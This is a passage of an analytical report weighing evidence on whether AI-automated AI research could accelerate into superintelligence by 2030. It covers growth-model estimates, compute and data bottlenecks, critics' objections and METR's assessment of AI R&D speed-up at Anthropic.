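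A bigger worry is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Chan and colleagues note that some inventions, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Crediting such gains to ideas alone would make r look higher than it would be in a lab with a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress may come from better data, and that a few inventions that depend on scale may account for much of the rest. It also finds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting them makes an intelligence explosion look more likely. The estimates of r also mostly ignore post-training and scaffolds, so the true r could be higher.

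Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. In a typical year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field roughly tripled. They guess that compute is about two-thirds of the research input. They divided the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs and got an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

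That figure also describes a company whose compute and staff were both growing. Automation would multiply the researchers without multiplying the chips they need for experiments. In the simplest formula for combining researchers and chips, extra labour then has only a third of the effect, so r falls by two-thirds. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate becomes about 0.3. The loop would slow down at any of these values. Whether this correction is right depends on how well more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers from two versions of its analysis.

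So the data can neither show that r is above 1 nor rule it out. Counting more papers probably won't help much, since the answer depends mainly on how research uses compute. Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers.

### The 15% threshold

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies after full automation, when the AI workforce grows in step with software quality. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers the present, when AI does only part of the work. It multiplies the strengths of the three links in the loop:

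r × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They base the last link on the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, which implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the score.

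For acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points would in turn have to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the recent past. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have more recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

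Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only one part of research, so making people four times as productive would raise total research effort less than fourfold. Both points suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being little use in research to being very useful. The latest point on the index may be worth much more than the first, just as going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

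The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. The table shows the threshold for several rates of improvement, assuming in each case that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6.3-fold (a doubling every 4.5 months) | 9% |
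| 10-fold | 7% |

All four rates come from published estimates. At the pace Chan and colleagues use in their 17-month example, the threshold falls to 9%, which matches the rough estimate of AI's current contribution. At tenfold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as a recent estimate for the whole of training, AI would already be past the threshold. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The estimates are too rough for the gap between 9% and 15% to mean much.

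AI can also speed up research before the loop crosses the threshold. If the three links multiply to a number s below 1, the loop eventually makes progress 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast as it would be without feedback, provided that the numbers of people and chips keep growing as before. At 9% a point, s is a little under 0.6, which would make progress about 2.4 times as fast. At s = 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast, still without self-sustaining acceleration.

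### How much acceleration superintelligence by 2030 would need

A lab could therefore speed up greatly without ever entering a self-sustaining loop. If automation made research ten times as fast on the first day but r were only 0.69, research would slow down from then on. With λ at 0.70, the tenfold speedup would take about 27 times as much research labour, which is modest compared with an AI workforce of millions.

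| Case | Time to a 512-fold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Today's pace continues | 40 months |
| r = 1.39, no initial jump | 17 months |
| r = 0.69, no initial jump | 9 years |
| r = 0.69, after a tenfold initial jump | 11 months |

The loop that slows down makes the gain first because it starts much faster. By the end of the 11 months, it has made the gain, though its speed has dropped to about one and a half times today's.

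Over more doublings, the order reverses. Ten years of software progress at today's pace would be about 27 doublings. After a tenfold jump with r at 0.69, they would take almost 50 years. Without the jump but with r at 1.39, the formula gives 19 months. Nobody should believe that figure, but a real loop that kept accelerating for even part of that progress would still be far ahead.

The 2030 deadline makes the initial jump more important. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting several months by the middle of 2028. If full automation came then, their 17-month example would end in about November 2029, with research ten times faster. If full automation came at the end of 2028, efficiency would rise only about 13-fold before 2030. A tenfold jump at the end of 2028 would raise efficiency about 600-fold in the same 12 months, even with r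 at 0.69.

Superintelligence by 2030 therefore requires a lot of progress in a short time, and self-sustaining acceleration is only one way to achieve it. If superintelligence is about three or four years of software progress away, at today's pace, when research becomes fully automated, a large one-time speed-up could be enough. If it is closer to ten years away, a one-time speed-up would have to be far larger than tenfold, or research would have to keep accelerating.

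Nobody knows the distance to superintelligence. Under the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, a 512-fold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 40 points on the Epoch index, or two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. An AI that matched the best human researchers and then improved by that much might well be superintelligent. Or it might be excellent at work that a computer can check and much weaker at other work, since the index measures only what its tests cover.

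A loop can also sustain itself at first and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process. Amdahl's law applies here too. If two steps take equal time and AI makes one of them a thousand times faster, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could also end an acceleration.

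Other models let AI improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between fields of research and lets higher economic output fund more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and just 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore easier to reach than a model of software alone suggests. But six years from now is the end of 2032, so the added effects could easily come too late to produce superintelligence before 2030.

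Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the estimates most relevant to the 2030 deadline. Its model includes an initial jump in speed, the returns to research effort, and a ceiling on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden guess that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They count progress from compute as well as software, so three of their years are a bigger step than three years of software progress alone. If they are roughly right and full automation comes by the end of 2028, automated research would probably produce three years' worth of progress before 2030, but probably not ten.

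## What could stop automated research from reaching superintelligence by 2030?

AI research needs labour, which full automation makes plentiful, but it also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, good judgement about what to try, and time for each training run to finish. The simplest growth model includes only labour. If any of the other inputs ran short, millions of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting. Even if the research went well, it could produce an AI that was superhuman at research and not much else.

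### Compute for experiments

A shortage of chips matters less if extra thinking can make up for it. Researchers with few chips can design each experiment more carefully, try ideas on small models first and drop the bad ones early. Economists describe this trade-off between labour and compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, extra labour can keep replacing compute. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits what any amount of labour can do, and at 0 extra labour adds nothing.

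Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when the price of computing fell steeply relative to researchers' pay. The more firms increase their compute per employee in response, the easier it must be to substitute one for the other. The estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. At that value, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent self-sustaining acceleration, provided that r is above 1.

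Frontier models grew enormously over the same decade, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their estimate, changing only the measure of compute. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could afford, which is its research compute divided by the training compute of its latest models. Computing got cheaper, but the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error easily includes zero. With σ that low, research could accelerate by itself only if it would also do so with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

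Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time. But if the true ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, slightly below the crucial value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

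Even with σ below 1, automation could still bring a one-time jump in speed. Suppose compute makes up two-thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill guess for OpenAI, and the number of experiments stays fixed. Under the formula that Whitfill and Wu use to combine labour and compute, unlimited labour could then multiply research effort by at most

1.5^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Largest possible gain from unlimited labour |
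|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |

A tenfold jump needs a σ of at least about 0.85. A σ of 0.9 would therefore rule out a runaway loop but still allow the sudden speed-up that matters most before 2030. A σ near zero would rule out both the loop and the speed-up.

The main reason for optimism is that small experiments may become more informative. If results from runs a thousandth of the frontier size carried over reliably, a lab could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. That fixed advantage wouldn't remove the limit, because experiments would still have to grow along with frontier models, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating would gradually loosen it. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at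 ever larger scales.

Direct self-modification could ease this shortage of compute. An AI that understood its own weights might predict the effects of many changes without running experiments. It could also test an edit by running the edited model, which usually takes far less compute than training a new one. It would still need some compute for tests, and more if its predictions were often wrong.

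### Methods that pay off only at scale

How much a lab can learn from small experiments depends on the kind of improvement it is looking for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave an influential estimate that better methods made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

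Researchers took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to the transformer from an older type of network, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate measurements would have predicted 21.7. Published estimates for things the experiments left out, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, leaving a gap of almost 300-fold.

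Gundlach and colleagues closed much of the gap by looking at how the gains changed with scale. Before the transformer, many language models used a network called an LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimated that switching to an early form of transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A smaller gain, which also depended on scale, came from the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. These two changes account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

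If future improvements are similar, a lab with a fixed amount of training compute might get little from new methods, however many researchers it had. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is the amount of training compute. If A and T are both 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods.

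Scale dependence also makes small experiments less reliable. A lab that tested the transformer only in a small run would have seen a fraction of its value at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable methods may even do worse than their predecessors at small scale. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis in which experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

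It also casts doubt on the growth rates that researchers use to estimate r. If a series of modern transformers is trained, each with a bigger budget than the last, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. But the same models are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A lab could therefore keep reporting rapid progress against an old baseline without improving on its current models.

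The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation, and the study doesn't cover later inventions such as reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used the record of published models to look for gains that grew with scale, and found the effect negligible. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that past progress favoured large scales.

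They doubt that future progress has to do the same. Researchers may have found methods that suit big budgets because budgets were growing, which gave them little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could search for ways to get more out of a fixed amount, as academic labs with few chips already do to some extent. Scale dependence may even help the richest labs. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), it could mean that a new method adds much more ability at a large fixed budget than at a small one. Training compute is also very unlikely to stop growing before 2030. The finding is a serious objection to a runaway loop on a fixed number of chips, but a weaker one to fast progress over the next three years.

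An AI that redesigned its own mind would face much the same problem. If the best redesign needed a larger model, the AI would have to find the chips to train and run it.

### Running short of data

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful worked examples for an AI already better than they are.

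In subjects where a computer can check the answer, labs can train models without supplying solutions. A model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem or a piece of code, a program grades them, and training reinforces whatever worked. Much of AI research suits this approach, since an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the resulting model is better. Chan and colleagues expect slower progress in subjects such as biology, where feedback from the real world can be slow, noisy or expensive.

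Somebody still has to decide what the checker should reward. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel answers Cindy Wu, a critic on X who says this is most of the work of making AGI. Vague goals have to become precise measures that an AI can't cheat on, and Wu thinks Patel skips this problem by assuming that AI will automate data. Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

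Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, studied public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial text. This work required no expertise in law or medicine, so automated researchers could plausibly take it over.

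This answers the objection quite well for pre-training, though Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering is a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about post-training, because AI could help design the practice tasks. So a shortage of data seems unlikely to stop progress in mathematics, programming or AI research before 2030, though it could easily hold back subjects where nobody knows how to grade answers quickly.

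Self-modification could only partly make up for a shortage of data. An AI might edit itself to learn more from each example, but it couldn't work out how a new drug affects people from what it already knows.

### Research taste and rare ideas

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. Taste matters less when the goal is to improve a single number, which is where AI agents do best, but even there they can run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much less, with each 1% gain in speed costing an estimated $2,500 or so.

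The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that success at narrow optimisation will carry over to the rest of AI research. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures at once. A model can score better in training without being more useful. Lambert remembers similar excitement between 2017 and 2022 about AutoML, which aimed to automate the search for architectures and settings, and says it never changed his own work.

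The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task they know how to specify. People would still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to put into words. He points to software companies, where AI now often writes almost all the code but products ship only moderately faster.

Those gaps may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models better AI as steadily reducing the share of research that only people can do. If that share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed of research under Amdahl's law would rise from 10 to 100 times the human pace. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow the rest of the research. A few such tasks could therefore cause little delay or take up most of the time left before 2030.

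Some sceptics make a more basic objection, that AGI needs new ideas about how minds work, which most researchers never have and a genius may have only a few times. If so, doing ordinary research ten times faster might not bring AGI much closer. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives this view some support, since one architecture change, from the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain (measured in doublings). Lambert also worries that AI will make the industry very good at step-by-step improvement without producing the next paradigm, such as models that keep learning while they work.

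AI's progress in mathematics gives some reason to think that it can have important ideas. Patel, quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes this to extraordinary persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and expects both to work in AI research. Good ideas about AI also often go untested because turning them into working programs is hard, and automated coding would help with that.

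The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a computer can check a proof in full, whereas a new approach to AI may look mediocre until somebody tests it with a lot of compute. If superintelligence needs one or two ideas of that kind, no growth model can reliably date it, since the ideas might come next year or not for decades.

Self-modification wouldn't make up for a lack of research taste, because an AI that is bad at choosing experiments would probably also be bad at choosing which parts of itself to change. But an AI that understood its own thinking could find ideas in it that no human researcher would think of.

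### Training runs that take months

More researchers can't make a training run finish sooner, and only about a dozen three-month runs would fit back to back before 2030. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite unless the time between AI generations falls rapidly towards zero, so the most extreme versions of the AI research loop would be impossible if training runs stayed as long as they are now.

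Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly post-training the same model, and also using efficiency gains to reach a given level of ability with less training. Suppose a lab made training 512 times as efficient, as in the 17-month example. It could repeat a 90-day run in about four hours, but that would only reproduce the old model. Or it could split the gain by training a new model for about 11 days with the equivalent of 64 times the old model's compute.

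Some improvements, such as software that runs an existing model more cheaply, need no training. Long training runs therefore seem more likely to make progress come in steps than to stop it. They matter most if full automation arrives late. A lab that reached it in the middle of 2029 would have time for only two three-month runs before 2030, so it would depend on post-training and better software for almost all its other improvements.

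Training time is the obstacle that self-modification would most clearly reduce. An AI that could reliably edit its own weights could improve without a training run, so each generation would take only as long as testing the edit. Some tests would still be slow, because an AI couldn't find out within an hour whether an edit had made it better at month-long projects.

### Ability that stays narrow

Even if a lab overcomes all of this and its research accelerates, the AI might still not be a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad ability to do useful work in the wider economy. The loop requires only the narrow ability, since better algorithms make the AI better at finding algorithms. This could continue even if the AI stayed mediocre at law, management or medicine.

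Their condition for broad acceleration has an additional term. Let A again be the quality of AI software. Suppose that when A rises by 1%, the rate of new improvements (dA/dt) rises by 1.2% once all the feedback is included. Any figure above 1% means that A grows at an increasing rate. For broad ability, one must also ask whether each further gain in A helps as much as the last. If that benefit shrinks by 0.3% every time A rises by 1%, the sum becomes

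1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9

Since 0.9 is below 1, growth in broad ability slows down while research speeds up.

In a more extreme case, broad ability could almost stop rising. If the first tripling of efficiency added seven points to an index of broad ability, and each later tripling added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 14 points, no matter how quickly the triplings came.

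Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. This acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check, including mathematics, games and much of programming. Chan and colleagues similarly say that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cyber security long before it is superhuman in general. Such a system could be extremely powerful without being a superintelligence.

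Patel replies that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school-level mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other subjects. Patel agrees that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. Yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. He expects AIs that are very good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and so to produce systems that are general in the way people are.

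Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system trying to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep updating its weights while it works. It could then learn other subjects much as a person does, though it would still need experience in them.

Broad ability has risen along with narrow ability in each generation of models, which supports Patel's view of the general direction. It is less clear that broad ability will keep pace. Models are already far better at solving famous mathematical problems than at editing videos, and superintelligence requires the weaker abilities to catch up too. If automated research works but doesn't produce superintelligence by 2030, the most likely reason seems to be that these weaker abilities lagged behind.

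Self-modification has no obvious advantage here. An AI that edited its own weights would also need a way to tell whether it had become better at law or medicine. If all its tests were in mathematics and programming, it would tend to improve in those subjects.

### Lambert's case for a loop that leaks

Lambert argues that each of these problems might waste some of the effort without stopping the loop completely. He says recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop, in which every generation brings a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost. He expects a "lossy" version instead, with progress that will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in retrospect.

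Each added agent helps a researcher less, partly because someone has to find work for it. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Full automation would remove the human manager, though Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem before long.

Companies may also limit automated research because their leaders have to divide scarce chips between research projects and paying customers. Lambert says that when he wrote, AI was mostly making local improvements with resources costing less than a million dollars a day. He thinks companies are unlikely to give AIs billions of dollars' worth of compute to run research on their own from start to finish. Local opposition to data centres could slow progress further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that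 such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Lambert's technical points are stronger than his organisational one. If AIs began to produce better research results per chip than people, a company that denied them chips would fall behind one that provided them. Governments or the companies themselves could still choose to keep control, but that would be a choice rather than a technical limit. They could make the same choice about self-modification, since whoever controls an AI's weights can prevent it from changing them. Lambert also allows that lossy progress could produce an AI able to replace most remote workers, which is close to the usual idea of AGI, but he rules out a rapid takeoff in the next few years.

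### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The gap is much smaller in the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which puts the gain at 9% against a threshold of 15%. Against the same threshold, Naam's figure would correspond to a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point on the Epoch index.

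Naam sums up his evidence in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7% for every doubling in tokens. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding test scores had suggested. Anthropic reports that stronger AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. Naam takes this as a sign that much of AI's help offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

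In the follow-up, Naam also considers whether adding more agents could make up for a weak loop. He finds that extra agents help much more with solving a problem faster than with solving harder problems, and that the gains on harder problems may level off altogether. He expects self-sustaining improvement to require conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make them repeatedly.

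These numbers describe a period in which people still direct much of the research. The count of experiments may have risen slowly because chips were scarce, in which case it reflects compute more than the agents' ability. It also weights every experiment equally, regardless of its value. Unlike Naam, Chan and colleagues think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Smith cites METR's guess that AI accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says he could be making the same mistake.

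If Naam is right, a self-sustaining loop before 2030 is unlikely, because the loop would have to become several times stronger within three years. Superintelligence by then would have to come from growing compute and a large one-time speed-up from automation, with a weak loop adding a little more. Naam still predicts improvement that will be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of nearly any other technology. Smith goes further in his introduction to Naam's first essay, saying that AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects, with or without an intelligence explosion.

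## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge the pace of AI research from figures that companies chose to publish, such as how much of their code AI writes. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The speed-up is likely real, but its size is very uncertain, and it doesn't show that the research loop can sustain itself.

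### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

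Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise the company's old pace. METR also saw the scores of newer, unreleased models, which make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. It could also see when most employees got access to each model, which was the only date available for the models Anthropic never released.

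METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

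The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about the spread of difficulty among the test tasks. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

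Estimates like this also depend heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. In an earlier calculation that ended with Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that growth was 1.9 times as fast as before if the speedup began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later improvement look larger than it was.

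METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. That percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

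If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If the pace is only 1.4 times what it was, the same share means AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Either would be a remarkable change in a year, but they imply quite different things about how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

### What the redactions leave uncheckable

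Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that it had seen this evidence and where it mattered, but not what it showed. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

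Readers can therefore examine the argument from the index, but not METR's main reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either. The evidence for it would be especially useful because the finding bears directly on the disputes about experiment compute and research taste. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

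Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research at the company, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. In addition, a member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither is a reason to reject the estimate. The redactions are a bigger problem, because they leave the public relying on METR's judgement of how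 much is due to AI.

### What AI does at the companies

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It put the share of its research that Claude leads at 26% in August, up from 1% in March. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the 26% figure in September. The share of research Claude leads is a better measure of how close the company is to full automation, because a model can write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person chose.

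AI performs best on research tasks where someone has already set a precise goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

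Claude agents have also carried out a whole research project, on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one well enough to bring out its abilities. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

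Evidence on research judgement is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This suggests that Claude's judgement improved over the five months between the two models. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong.

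OpenAI's agents do similar work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Use of agents varies widely within the company. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by then researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that this measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they do. Humans had to intervene in more than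 half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

OpenAI says that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures of activity. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), separates research inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. That separation matters because, as Naam found, tokens per researcher at OpenAI have risen far faster than experiments have.

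By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal index of ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment in its organisation.

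Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, sounded more positive a few weeks later. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark may reflect progress since the October study, or a looser standard. Without new measurements, the October finding is better evidence of how fast DeepMind was moving.

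The companies may well have had different experiences, since they use different models and organise their research differently. They also measure progress with their own indexes, so a steady trend at one is hard to compare with a steeper trend at another. DeepMind's result still shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without a visible change in how quickly its models improve.

All of these contributions are ordinary research help, and none of the measurements involves direct self-modification.

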